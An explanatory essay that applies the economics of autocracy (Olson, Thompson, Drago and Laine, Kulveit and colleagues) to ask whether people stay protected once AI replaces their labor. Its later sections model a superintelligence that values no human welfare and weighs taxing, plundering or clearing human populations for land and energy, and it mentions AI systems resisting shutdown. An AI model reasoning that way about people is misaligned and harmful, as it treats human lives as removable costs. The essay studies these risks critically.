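# Why rulers kept subject populations alive, and whether those reasons outlast human labor

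## What a ruler gains and loses by keeping people alive

For most of recorded history, small armed groups have ruled much larger populations that could not easily leave or remove them. Some rulers built schools and canals for their subjects. Many took a share of the harvest and gave little back, and some let their subjects starve, drove them off the land or killed them. Scholars disagree about why rulers acted so differently, but what their subjects produced is usually a good part of the explanation, since a ruler who killed farmers lost the taxes they would have paid. AI systems and robots may come to do that work. If labor was what protected subject populations, they could lose that protection once rulers no longer need their labor. If other things protected them as well, how much protection remains would depend on what those things are and how strong they are.

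A ruler here is whoever controls force over a population, usually a state or an elite, but in some arguments about the future an AI system. A subject population is the people under that power who cannot easily escape it.

### Five treatments

A ruler can do five things with a subject group:

- invest in it, by paying for schooling, health care or irrigation that will make people more productive or better off later;
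- tax it, by taking a share of what people produce, in money, goods, forced labor or military service;
- neglect it, by spending nothing on people while leaving them where they are;
- expel it;
- kill it.

Rulers combine these policies. Most peasants probably lived under rulers who taxed their villages and otherwise neglected them. Expelling a group and killing it both count as removal because, unlike neglect, they end the ruler's dealings with the group.

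It is easy to mistake evidence about one treatment for evidence about another, and this weakens arguments. If a government with large oil revenues spends little on schools, that is evidence about investment, but by itself it gives little reason to expect killing. A conqueror may leave a people in place, and they may still live for generations under heavy taxes and recurrent hunger. The treatments also require different things of the ruler. Investment costs money now for a return that may be decades away, while neglect costs nothing and requires nobody to carry it out. Expulsion requires somewhere for people to go. Killing requires people willing to do it, and a later ruler cannot reverse it the way they could reopen a school.

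A farming village can go on feeding itself if its ruler ignores it, and may prefer to be ignored, but a city household with no land or wages will starve if the ruler stops its food. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could cause this kind of deprivation without anyone ordering it. The paper distinguishes "relative disempowerment", in which people stay well off but lose their say over the economy, from "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy. Absolute disempowerment would come mostly through prices, as AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and suppliers stop making goods for customers who have little to spend. This is an argument from incentives, not a forecast, but it is a reason to watch neglect as closely as removal.

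### The bookkeeping

A simple inequality helps to keep the arguments apart. Per household and per year, a ruler who weighs only gains and losses keeps a group if

(share taken × output) + (value placed on their lives) + (cost of removing them) ≥ (upkeep the ruler pays) + (cost of control) + (gain from using their land and energy otherwise)

The left side lists what the ruler would lose or have to spend by removing the household, and the right side lists what the ruler would save or gain. Upkeep is the cost of keeping people alive for a year, and only the part they do not cover themselves counts here. The cost of control is spending on policing and garrisons. The value placed on lives is whatever the ruler would give up, out of faith, kinship, pride or respect for law, to keep people alive even if they yielded nothing. It can be negative when a ruler hates a group.

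The inequality is a useful aid because most claims about why rulers spare people concern one or two of its terms. It is not a finding. Rulers may never have reasoned this way, and there is no agreed method for measuring the value of lives in the same units as grain.

Two invented households under the same ruler illustrate these gains and losses. The first household farms land that would be worth 10 as pasture. It produces 100 a year and feeds itself, and the ruler takes 30 and spends 5 on controlling it. The second household produces nothing and needs 20 a year to stay alive.

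| Per household and year | Farming household | Household without work |
|---|---|---|
| Share taken × output | 30 | 0 |
| Upkeep the ruler pays | 0 | 20 |
| Cost of control | 5 | 5 |
| Gain from other use of land and energy | 10 | 10 |
| Balance before the value of lives and the cost of removal | +15 | −35 |

A ruler gains by keeping the farming household alive, since 30 exceeds 15 even without counting the value placed on lives or the cost of removal. The economist Mancur Olson called a ruler in this position a "stationary bandit", one who stays and taxes instead of plundering and leaving. For the household without work, the right side comes to 35, and only the value placed on lives and the cost of removal can match it.

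Between these two cases, a household can support itself completely and still leave the ruler worse off than if it were gone. The ruler's share covers the 15 only if the farming household produces at least 50. At an output of 40, the ruler takes 12 and the household keeps 28, more than the 20 it needs. But the ruler would do better with pasture and nobody to police, as some at the Mongol court proposed for the farmland of north China in the thirteenth century. A productive household's margin of 15 also doesn't protect it from a ruler who hates it, because a value on lives of −20 outweighs that margin unless removal is costly.

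As people's output falls, a ruler loses the reason to invest in them before losing the reason to keep them alive. Suppose that schooling costs the ruler 10 a year per household and raises output by half. When output is 100, the ruler takes 30 percent of the extra 50, or 15, which more than covers the schooling. When output is 60, the ruler's share of the extra 30 is only 9, which doesn't cover it. But even without schooling, the household still yields the ruler 18 against costs of 15, so the ruler gains by keeping it. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar from AI, which they call "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and individuals have less reason to train people for a task they think a machine will take over, even before the machine can do it. So spending on people could fall long before any threat to their lives, and need not lead to one.

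A ruler pays most of the cost of removal once, while the other terms in the inequality recur every year, so the one-time cost has to be converted to a yearly figure. Let K be the one-time cost and δ the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 for how much next year's gain counts against this year's. A loss of x every year, starting now, is equivalent to a loss of x / (1 − δ) today, so a ruler who loses x a year by keeping a household will still keep it as long as x is no more than (1 − δ) × K, which is the yearly figure to use in the inequality. If removal costs 400, that figure is 20 for a patient ruler with a discount factor of 0.95 and 80 for an impatient one with a discount factor of 0.8.

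A ruler's patience normally protects people who produce, because a patient ruler will not wreck next year's tax base for this year's plunder. But it may endanger people who produce nothing. If a household costs 35 a year and yields nothing, and the ruler does not value its members' lives, a patient ruler gains by removing it (20 is less than 35), while an impatient one does not (80 is more than 35).

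The inequality leaves out the ruler's other income because a ruler with large revenues from oil or AI receives them whether or not the household lives. Those revenues make the household's upkeep affordable but give the ruler no reason to pay for it. They could still matter by raising the value the ruler places on lives, since 20 a year is a smaller sacrifice for a rich ruler than for a poor one.

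### Which reasons depend on labor

Taxes on work, tribute in goods, and military service all depend entirely on people's labor. So does the value of children as future workers, which gives a ruler a reason to feed them. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, argue that states that needed educated workers and motivated soldiers also had reason to build schools and extend political rights. In South Korea and Taiwan, they argue, such investment under autocrats helped bring about democracy two generations later.

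People also matter to a ruler as customers, but mainly while they earn wages. Consumer spending makes up around 70 percent of US output, and a government can tax it. Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work. Without wages, most of that spending would have to come from property or from the ruler, and a ruler who hands out $20 and taxes back $4 has still spent $16. People who own property could still spend money of their own, for as long as the law protects what they own.

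What a ruler loses by removing a population depends partly on labor. Workers can strike, which hurts only a ruler who needs their work. Armies and police forces also draw their members from the population, which Kulveit and colleagues argue restrains a ruler in two ways. A government that harms the people its soldiers come from risks a coup, or an army that stands aside while others overthrow it. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, and even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services. AI could weaken both restraints through surveillance that catches unrest early and weapons that need no crew. Other deterrents would remain. People can hide and fight whether or not anyone wants to employ them, and foreign governments may object as much to a massacre of people who don't work as to a massacre of people who do. But the ability to rebel can also endanger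 a group, because it makes the group harder to control and so gives the ruler more reason to remove it.

Religion, kinship, prestige and law do not depend directly on labor. A ruler who believes that God forbids killing the innocent has that reason in bad harvests as well as good ones, and rulers and religious bodies have long fed some people who would never work again. It is unclear how much these reasons depend on labor indirectly. Kulveit and colleagues make the strong claim that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because they needed human participation. People write, interpret and enforce the laws, and a harmful ideology could do only limited damage while it needed living communities to carry it.

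The word "only" seems too strong for the paper's evidence. The paper shows convincingly that need and good treatment have gone together, and that states which live on oil and other rents, and so need their citizens less, tend to answer to them less. This is compatible with rulers also placing some value on lives apart from labor, but too little for anyone to notice while the need for labor explained most of how they treated people. The past is a poor guide to the size of this value, because rulers have rarely had to decide whether to support nearly everyone for nothing. The people whom societies fed without return were usually few, and the work of others supported them.

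### The premise about AI

The argument that labor's protection will lapse assumes that AI and robots will come to do nearly all work for less than a person's upkeep. The cost condition is the harder one to meet, because machines could do better work than people and still cost more than a person's upkeep. Suppose a machine can do a household's yearly work for 40. An employer will then pay the household up to 40 for the same work, and the household, which needs 20, can live on that and pay some tax. If the machine's price falls to 15, nobody has reason to pay the household more than 15, and it can no longer live by working.

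Even then, the household would produce something. If it keeps all of the 15 it earns, the ruler has to add only 5, and the right side of the inequality is 20 instead of 35. The other terms could change more. If AI can put the household's land and energy to uses worth 50 a year instead of 10, the right side for a household without work rises from 35 to 75. Competition for land and energy could matter more than the loss of wages, and the size of the effect depends on how scarce they turn out to be.

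In December 2026, the world is still some way from this premise. AI agents write software and carry out office tasks with little supervision, and robots work in factories and warehouses, but pay and benefits still made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). That puts 2026 on track to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. On a different measure, labor's share fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 to 52.8 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as Popular Information's *a new low for american workers* reports. Neither figure is a good measure of how much work AI has replaced. Pay can rise while its share falls, if profits rise faster, and Roytburg (2026), in *I don't think there's a floor*, cites EY-Parthenon economist Gregory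 Daco's finding that the productivity gains behind the record low largely predate the AI boom. Daco also sees no reason for the decline to stop at 50 percent. Output per hour grew by 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, and growth would probably be much faster if machines were taking over most work.

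Automation can change what a government gains from its people long before human labor stops being needed. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a fairly mild case for the European Union, where most countries tax labor more heavily than capital. Machines take over a further 5 percent of tasks in private business and 2.5 percent in public services, and each of those tasks initially becomes 20 percent cheaper. Everyone still has a job, and wages rise. Output grows by 12 percent, but at unchanged tax rates the budget deficit worsens by nearly one percent of value added, because a larger share of income goes to capital, which is taxed less than wages.

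That holds if health care, education and other public services grow as people demand more of them. If the government holds services fixed in real terms, the deficit improves by 1.5 percent of value added. The economists do not predict which governments will choose, and a government could also raise taxes on capital. The model does estimate the fiscal incentive to invest less in people, but not any incentive to remove them.

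Wages may be a poor early sign of worse harm. Kulveit and colleagues include an illustrative model in which machines take over a growing share of tasks until none remain for people. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last tasks are gone.

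## The view that people are kept because they produce

If labor protected subject populations, even a ruler who cared nothing for them should have had reason to keep them alive and working. Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, gives an example from China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country, taxed people heavily, and kept much of the money for themselves. Yet most people under one warlord, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently much preferred him to the roving bandits his army fought, even though the bandits soon moved on and Feng kept taxing them.

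Olson argued that a bandit who moves on gains nothing from next year's harvest, so he may as well take everything he can carry. A bandit who stays and keeps other thieves out can take a regular share instead. People who know they will keep the rest go on planting and saving, and the bandit gets more than he could have plundered. He also gains by forbidding anyone to murder or maim his subjects, because they pay him taxes. He gains by paying for order and roads, too, whenever these raise his revenue by more than they cost. Olson likened this ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, and thought it misleading to compare him to a wolf.

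Olson said little about people who yield nothing, but he argued that hunter-gatherers had hardly any reason to conquer their neighbors or keep slaves, since captives could not produce enough beyond their own food to justify guarding them. In this example, people without a surplus are not worth ruling, but whether anyone would gain by killing them depends on other things, such as whether both groups want the same hunting ground.

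### What a ruler who stays will take and spend

Suppose people produce 100 when untaxed, and output falls as the tax rate rises, so that it equals 100 × (1 − t), where t is the rate from 0 to 1. Revenue is then 100 × t × (1 − t). At a rate of 40 percent, output is 60 and the ruler collects 24. At 50 percent, output is 50 and the ruler collects 25. At 60 percent, output is 40 and the ruler collects 24 again. At 100 percent, people produce nothing, so the ruler collects nothing. A ruler who wants the most revenue therefore sets the rate at 50 percent. This limits how much the ruler takes, but people still produce only half of what they would untaxed, and lose half of that to the ruler.

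The same share determines how much the ruler spends on public goods. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, call the ruler's stake in total output "encompassing" because a lasting share of what everyone produces gives the ruler an interest in all of it. A ruler who takes half of any extra output recovers a unit of spending only if it adds at least two units of output, so the ruler keeps spending until the last unit spent adds exactly two. A ruler who takes a third stops when the last unit adds three. Society as a whole would gain most if spending continued until the last unit added one.

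This can greatly benefit the people under such a ruler. Suppose that, at the 50 percent rate, spending an amount G on schools, health and order adds 20 × √G to output. A ruler who cares only about income will spend 25, because one more unit would add just under two to output, and the ruler's half of that would be less than the unit spent. Output rises from 50 to 150. The ruler's income, after paying for the public goods, doubles from 25 to 50, and what people keep after tax triples from 25 to 75.

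Olson also argued that a ruler will seize an asset when it is worth more than the taxes it would yield during the rest of the ruler's time in power. A king who expects to fall within a year, for example, may gain more by taking a farmer's oxen than by taxing what the farmer grows with them.

McGuire and Olson also proved that a majority whose members earn their living in the market will take less from the rest of society than an autocrat would, because high taxes reduce its own earnings too. If it earns a large enough share of all income, it redistributes nothing to itself. A majority with no income from work or property would lose this restraint and have the same reason as an autocrat to push taxes to the revenue-maximizing rate. But its members could live on the money, so it would matter much more who controls the taxes once people stop earning.

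### When machines do the producing

Olson and McGuire were not writing about a ruler who could do without workers. McGuire (2015), in *Investment in Public Capital, Distribution, and Governance*, describes their 1996 model as one in which output varied with public spending while the supply of labor stayed fixed. In his later version, people choose how much to work, but output is zero if nobody works. To show what happens when people become unnecessary, a model would have to give the ruler a second source of income.

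Let h be people's productivity compared with today, falling from 1 toward 0 as machines undercut them, and suppose that spending on people, G, raises only what people produce. At the 50 percent tax rate, they produce h × (50 + 20 × √G). The last unit of spending then returns 5h / √G to the ruler, who stops adding to it when this return equals one, at G = 25h². The table's figures for income from machines are invented.

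| People's productivity (h) | Spending on people | Taxes from people | Income from machines | Ruler's income after spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 75 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 6.25 | 25 | 100 | 118.75 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 7 | 300 | 306 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

When people's productivity halves, spending on them falls by three quarters. This rate depends on the square root in the formula, and a different formula would give a different rate. In the last row, the ruler could pay for the original schools and clinics forty times over but has no financial reason to fund them. The ruler would probably spend more on power lines, ports and policing data centers, and people living nearby might benefit somewhat.

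Olson expected rulers to confiscate assets mainly when they had little time left in power. But if machines on a family's land would yield more than the family will ever pay in taxes, a patient ruler also gains by seizing it. The main restraint left in the model is that other owners may get scared and stop investing, which matters only if the ruler needs their investment.

### Less spending on people

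Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine apply this reasoning to AI in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They think states, companies and other large organizations look after ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten these organizations' hold on power by voting or revolting. As AI takes over people's work, they expect states and companies to rely on income from AI, much as some governments rely on oil. Schools, support for small businesses and a safety net for people between jobs will then no longer pay for themselves. Drago and Laine call this loss of the incentive to invest in people the "intelligence curse".

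Drago and Laine expect the effect to be stronger with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, which gives a government some reason to develop other industries, and even an oil state needs people to work the wells and staff the ministries and the army. AI that could do all of those jobs would remove both that reason and that need. If they are right, people would fare worse than in even the most neglectful oil state.

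Some jobs might survive because people prefer a human to do them, and teaching is a common example. Drago and Laine accept that parents will want human teachers, but point out that this preference doesn't pay for schools. The state would no longer earn anything from educated workers, and parents without wages could not hire a teacher themselves.

Drago and Laine would also say that the curse has taken hold once rich countries get as large a share of their revenue from AI companies and the firms that use AI as Norway or Saudi Arabia gets from oil. Oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of revenue in the average country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Norway is a difficult case for their argument, as they acknowledge, because its people live very well. The share of revenue measures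 how much a government needs its people's work, and a government can still choose to spend on people whose work it doesn't need.

Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about taxes and add that redistribution would give the state more power over the people who receive it. A government could tax AI companies and use the money to replace people's lost wages, but those people would then depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on them for revenue.

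The most direct prediction writers draw from the loss of human labor is that rulers will invest less in people, since this requires no malice and no change in what rulers want. The main doubt is how far rulers base such decisions on financial return. Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't determine what a society will do, and that cultures and institutions can resist them, but they think incentives prevail in the long run.

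### Could owners do without customers?

People who no longer work might still be useful as customers. Machines can build cars, the objection goes, but somebody has to buy them, so the owners of the machines will want ordinary people to have money.

In a hypothetical economy that produces 1,000 worth of goods a year, workers receive 600 in wages, which they spend on goods, and owners receive 400. Machines then replace all the workers, and the whole 1,000 goes to the owners. If the owners give 600 to the former workers, who spend it in the owners' shops, the owners get their money back but have given up 600 worth of goods. Before automation they received labor in return for those goods, and now they receive nothing. They would have been better off keeping the goods, or using the machines to make something they wanted more.

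The owners' demand can therefore replace the workers' if the owners find uses for the full 1,000. Drago and Laine expect them to. States want territory, and people with enormous fortunes may want to colonize Mars or secure their own position, either of which could absorb vast resources. Long before AI, Olson noticed the same thing about autocrats. A ruler can eat and wear only so much, but the appetite for armies, prestige and larger domains is much harder to satisfy. He thought a large share of the Soviet Union's output went to satisfying its dictators.

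Owners might not even need to sell anything. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it has to sell cars to pay for its food, clothing, cooks and gardeners. With good enough technology, it could convert the factory to build robots that grow its food and cotton and look after the house. Measured GDP would fall and the state would lose the taxes on the car sales, but the family would live as well as before. A single family could hardly make its own computer chips and medicines, so some trade would probably continue, though it need not include many people. *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a group of 10,000 owners who trade among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves.

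Kulveit and colleagues think even the owners' wants could eventually matter little. As AI systems take over more decisions about what to buy and build, almost all economic activity might go into running and expanding AI, with no human as the final customer.

The objection has more force while the change is under way, because a bakery cannot switch to making rockets overnight. If owners at first want to spend or invest only 700 of their 1,000, goods worth 300 go unsold and some businesses close. Firms that sell to ordinary households would suffer most, and they might press the government to tax AI companies and give the money to their customers. Owners as a whole would lose, but a supermarket chain that pays little of the tax could gain. Olson argued that narrow interest groups have little reason to care how much everyone else loses from their gains, which in this case might help people without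 wages. The help may not last. Drago and Laine expect most consumer businesses to gradually fail as their customers lose money, and those businesses would presumably lose influence on governments too.

### Less political voice

Scholars disagree about why rulers granted political rights, so it is harder to say whether people would lose them. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a coauthor of *Gradual Disempowerment*, credits competition between states. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he argued that countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built more productive economies and better armies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He regards liberal democracy as an aberration of the last two or three centuries, and expects states to lose their reason for it once AI does the work and the fighting.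 Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, had raised a similar possibility in a 2021 essay, asking whether democracy was a fad.

Drago and Laine give a much older example of technology changing who holds power, from *Anarchy as Architect* (2024) by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were highly effective, but bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers, who dominated the battlefield, could have them. Iron let rulers arm much of the population. Massed infantry replaced the charioteers, power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. An army of machines could reverse this, since whoever owned it would need hardly any soldiers.

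Carvalho puts more weight on fear. Following the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, he argues that European elites of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries gave up wealth and power to prevent riots and strikes, which threatened their safety and their factories' output. AI would remove the danger to output. He thinks surveillance could deal with much of the remaining danger, and that AI-generated virtual worlds might leave many people too absorbed to protest.

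Duvenaud expects protest to increase at first. If 30 or 40 percent of people had no job, they would have time to block roads every day, and he thinks a state that allowed this would collapse. Governments today also have to let people move freely because they need workers to reach their jobs. Without that need, he argues, whichever party held power would restrict civil liberties. He also expects people who live on state payments to become less tolerant of one another. One person's wages take nothing from a neighbor, but if the total budget is fixed, a larger payment to one group means a smaller one to another. He concedes that this argument is weaker if people can persuade the government to raise the total.

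Even where governments leave rights in place, people might find them hard to use. Kulveit and colleagues point out that AI may come to draft legislation, interpret it and decide cases. The law could then grow so complicated that citizens could not understand or invoke it without help from AI.

Olson's account of how democracy began gives much less reason to expect it to end when human labor does. He argued that democracy emerged where several leaders each wanted to be the autocrat and none could defeat the others. After England's seventeenth-century civil wars, no faction could rule alone, and none had any reason to let William and Mary do so. They settled for a Parliament that included them all, with independent judges and a Bill of Rights as insurance against one another. This explanation does not depend on ordinary people's productivity. If Olson is right, democracy could outlast wages,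 as long as AI does not let one leader overpower the rest.

But Olson explained the later spread of the vote differently. He suggested, in a brief aside, that excluded groups gained it partly because people who already had the vote profited from dealing with them, and partly because they could make themselves hard to suppress. Usefulness matters in this explanation, as it does in Duvenaud's. So the end of human labor might weaken powerful factions' reasons for including everyone else more than it weakens a stalemate between those factions.

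People may also be able to keep rights that they could no longer win. In the discussion under *The benevolence of the butcher*, a commenter doubted that US democracy survives mainly because labor receives 60 percent of income rather than zero. The commenter argued that voters would still control a state that can tax by force, and that if AI systems reliably followed a formal chain of command, laws and offices might matter more than they do now. The essay's author replied that institutions might survive "for a while, out of inertia", but would give way as officials and owners discovered what they could get away with. Neither view has been tested directly, because no modern democracy has had to do without its citizens' work.

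### Loss of life

In Olson's model, a ruler has no reason to kill people who have stopped producing. The ruler collects nothing from them and spends nothing on them, so would be no richer if they died. An argument that they would die needs another assumption, such as that they cannot feed themselves, that machines could make better use of their land and energy, or that the ruler is afraid of them.

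Drago and Laine mostly imply this step. They write that powerful actors would have no economic reason to "keep you around", and that in the worst case people could not earn enough to subsist and "no one will step in to save them". This would be death by neglect, and they assert without much argument that nobody would help. Elsewhere in the series they accept that great abundance could leave people "alive and materially well-off" after losing their power, but they worry that these people could do nothing if the arrangement changed.

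Carvalho goes further, in a scenario he presents as a tail risk. He writes that the elite "might see no reason for the masses to exist" once AI and robots can supply what it wants more efficiently. He says the population could be "left for dead, or worse", and that this logic, taken to its end, leaves a tiny elite served by robots, with everyone else eliminated. But greater efficiency is only a reason not to employ people, and he does not explain who would eliminate them or what the killers would gain from it.

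Carvalho does argue that rulers would lose sympathy for their subjects. Feudal lords were often brutal, but they lived among stewards, clerks, butchers and blacksmiths and owed them traditional obligations. An elite with robots could live apart from everyone else, and he expects its sense of a shared identity with them to fade. If so, how much rulers value their subjects' lives would also depend on labor, because work brings the two groups into contact. This seems to be his most important addition to the argument, but it explains indifference better than it explains killing. Living close to their peasants also did not reliably make lords merciful.

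The need for labor may also have protected whole populations better than it protected any one group within them, since a ruler who depended on peasants in general could still do without a particular village. In replies posted under the essay *The benevolence of the butcher*, its author argues that a modern state that killed most of its people would collapse. He grants that medieval societies kept functioning after the Black Death killed an enormous share of their people, and suggests that their rulers lacked the means to kill on that scale.

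The writers who argue in more detail that people could die rely on scarcity. In a 2011 essay, Peter Frase, a writer on the American left, described four possible futures. In the one he called "exterminism", a few people control the machines that do the work, but there are too few resources for everyone to live well, so the rich would gain from the deaths of the poor. Kulveit and colleagues call human extinction plausible partly because humans need substantial resources on a global scale to flourish, and could not secure them if they had permanently lost their influence.

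Duvenaud is the most specific about when the danger would come. He told Wiblin that most people would probably be better off in the short run, as goods and services became cheaper, and that this could last a long time. The danger would come after the machine economy had doubled enough times to run short of land or power. The government might then see a family living quietly on an acre as "criminally decadent," because the same land and energy could run perhaps millions of virtual beings it considered more deserving.

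He gives a 70 to 80 percent chance of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values. But he admits he has no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not go on collecting a small rent forever. He compares humans to the English aristocracy, which owned the land and largely missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution, and to kings who became figureheads. These are good examples of owners losing control of an economy that outgrew them, but weak evidence that such owners die, since England's aristocrats mostly went on living comfortably.

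## The view that an unchallengeable ruler still profits from living subjects

A ruler that nobody could punish or escape might still lose by killing its subjects. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than the best humans. He assumes it places no value on human welfare and tries to acquire all the resources it can. In his running example, it makes paperclips and needs zinc that people own.

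Thompson weakens people's position step by step and asks each time whether the ruling system would take everything they have. He concludes that it would do so only if people could not punish it or leave, and it cared little about the future.

### Four cases

At first, governments can still punish the AI system, for instance by fining it or limiting its electricity. Stealing zinc saves it the market price, so it steals whenever it expects to go unpunished. People will let a theft pass if they would lose more by punishing it (say, 80) than they lost from the theft (say, 50), and the system can predict this. People may therefore tolerate small thefts for a long time, even if they can deter large ones.

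Thompson next supposes that no government can punish the system, but that several equally strong AI systems each rule their own area. People can respond to plunder by moving some of their zinc production to the area of a rival that takes less. A ruler that takes everything gets one large haul and much less afterwards, so a patient ruler takes a smaller share and people stay. This protects people only if they can take what the ruler wants with them. Miners who leave can't take the zinc deposit, and a ruler with mining machines might prefer that they leave.

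In the third case people cannot leave, and the superintelligence becomes Olson's stationary bandit. It can plunder them once, after which they have less reason to produce and yield little, or it can tax them every year. With a discount factor δ, a yearly tax is worth tax / (1 − δ) in total. Plunder is worth plunder now + δ × plunder later / (1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives Thompson's condition for taxing:

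discount factor × (plunder now − plunder later) ≥ plunder now − tax

Suppose the ruler can either plunder 100 now and 10 a year after that, or tax 40 a year starting now. The condition becomes δ × 90 ≥ 60, so the ruler taxes if its discount factor is at least 0.67. At a discount factor of 0.8, taxing is worth 200 and plundering 140, but at 0.5, taxing is worth 80 and plundering 110.

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Some AI safety researchers propose building systems that care only about the near future, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns against this because, in his model, impatient rulers plunder. But a long potential life may not be enough to make a ruler patient. Olson's king plundered when he expected to fall within a year, and an AI system that expected a rival to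 replace it could have the same reason to plunder.

A patient ruler might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate in advance, if people then produced enough extra to make up for it. Thompson extends the argument to slavery. A patient owner would feed, educate and give medical care to slaves wherever this increased their output over time, and would avoid cruelty that reduced it. This is a reason to keep people alive, but they would live only as well as their output justified.

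In Thompson's last case, the ruler has no long-term interest in its subjects. The superintelligence has only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AI systems have a weak hold on the same zinc. Drawing on the economist Peter Leeson's study of banditry in precolonial west central Africa, Thompson argues that people can protect themselves by producing only what they need to live. This leaves little to steal, so a system that wants more zinc has to pay for it in advance. It will pay if its discount factor is at least the value of ignoring people divided by the value of trading with them. If ignoring them is worth 30 and trading with them is worth 50, the discount factor must be at least 0.6. A less patient system leaves them at subsistence.

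This works because nobody can steal zinc that people have not yet produced. Thompson also assumes that the system has better uses for its energy and attention than robbing people who produce so little. That seems reasonable if all they have is a small stock of zinc. But people who grow only their own food still occupy land, which can be taken whether or not they work.

### What the ruler could do without them

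Suppose human output shrinks a thousandfold. The ruler can now plunder 0.1 at once and 0.01 each year afterward, or tax 0.04 a year. The required discount factor is still 0.67, because 0.06 / 0.09 equals 60 / 90. By Thompson's condition, a patient ruler would keep taxing people who yielded almost nothing.

The model gives this result because it compares only different ways of taking from people. It leaves out what the ruler could do with their land and energy. To include that, suppose the ruler can also clear the land, which means removing the people and using machines there instead. Let R be the yearly income from the cleared land and energy, and K the one-time cost of removal, converted to a yearly figure as before. Taxing then beats clearing only if

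tax + (1 − discount factor) × K ≥ R

A ruler will keep taxing people only if that is more profitable than either plundering or clearing them. This condition leaves out anything the ruler could seize while clearing them, which would make clearing more attractive. The table uses a discount factor of 0.9 and a removal cost of 100, equivalent to 10 a year.

| Situation | Yearly tax | Yearly cost of removal | Yearly income from cleared land and energy | Ruler's better choice |
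|---|---|---|---|---|
| People produce as before | 40 | 10 | 25 | Tax |
| Human output falls a thousandfold | 0.04 | 10 | 25 | Clear |
| People produce as before, but machines use land better | 40 | 10 | 60 | Clear |

The ruler passes Thompson's test in all three rows, since its discount factor of 0.9 is above 0.67. Yet in the last row, where people work as productively as ever, it still gains by removing them. Patience makes removal more attractive. A less patient ruler, with a discount factor of 0.7, would also pass the test, but its yearly cost of removal would be 30, high enough that it would keep the people in every row.

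A ruler would not need to clear all the land. If people could live on land that machines had little use for, R would be low there, and the ruler could leave them that land and take the rest. They would be much poorer, but the ruler would have no economic reason to remove them.

### Comparative advantage

In a footnote, Thompson gives a reason to expect people's output to keep some value. A superintelligence might be better than people at making zinc, but it would do better to leave the zinc to them if it could use the same processing power for something it values far more, such as interstellar engineering. People would then have what economists call a comparative advantage in zinc, because they would give up less to make it.

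In this invented example, an AI system and a person can each spend a day making computer chips or zinc.

| | Chips in a day | Kilos of zinc in a day | Chips given up per kilo of zinc |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The AI system is better at making both chips and zinc, but it gives up ten times as many chips as the person does for each kilo of zinc it makes. If she makes 5 kilos of zinc and trades each for one chip, she gets 5 chips instead of the one she could have made herself. The AI system gets the zinc for 5 chips instead of giving up 10 to make it. Both would gain from this trade every day.

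But the AI system will never pay more than 2 chips a kilo, since at any higher price it would make the zinc itself, so the person can earn at most 10 chips a day. If a day's food costs 3 chips, she can live on her wages and pay some tax. If it costs 15, she cannot live on them, even though comparative advantage ensures that trading leaves her better off than making her own chips.

Better technology could move her wage either way. If the AI system becomes able to make 200 kilos of zinc a day, it gives up only half a chip for each kilo, and the most she can earn falls to 2.5 chips. If it instead becomes able to make 1,000 chips a day but no more zinc than before, the most she can earn rises to 100. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) reaches a more general result for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. As computing power expands, wages approach what the computing resources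 needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere.

### Wages below the cost of food

Wages could fall below the cost of staying alive even if everyone had a job. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, considers AI that can replace people in every kind of work. Putting such systems to work has the same effect on wages as adding a vast number of workers. He uses a standard formula for output:

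output = technology × labor^a × capital^b × land^c, with a + b + c = 1

In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and AI increases the labor supply a thousandfold before anyone can build more factories, railroads and other capital. The wage falls by about 94 percent. If capital also grows a thousandfold and only land stays fixed, the wage falls by half. Technology would have to become twice as productive to offset that drop.

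The second fall is small for such an enormous expansion, so technical progress could hide the scarcity of land for a long time. Barnett thinks wages may well rise for many years after such AI arrives, because it would also speed up research and construction. But he argues that technology cannot improve forever. Productivity growth of just 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slowed, adding AI workers would push wages down again because land and energy are limited.

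Before the Industrial Revolution, population growth often pushed wages down to subsistence. Wages could not stay below that level for long, because workers starved and the survivors' labor became more valuable. If AI does the same work, wages can keep falling to the cost of running the AI, which could be far less than the cost of feeding a person.

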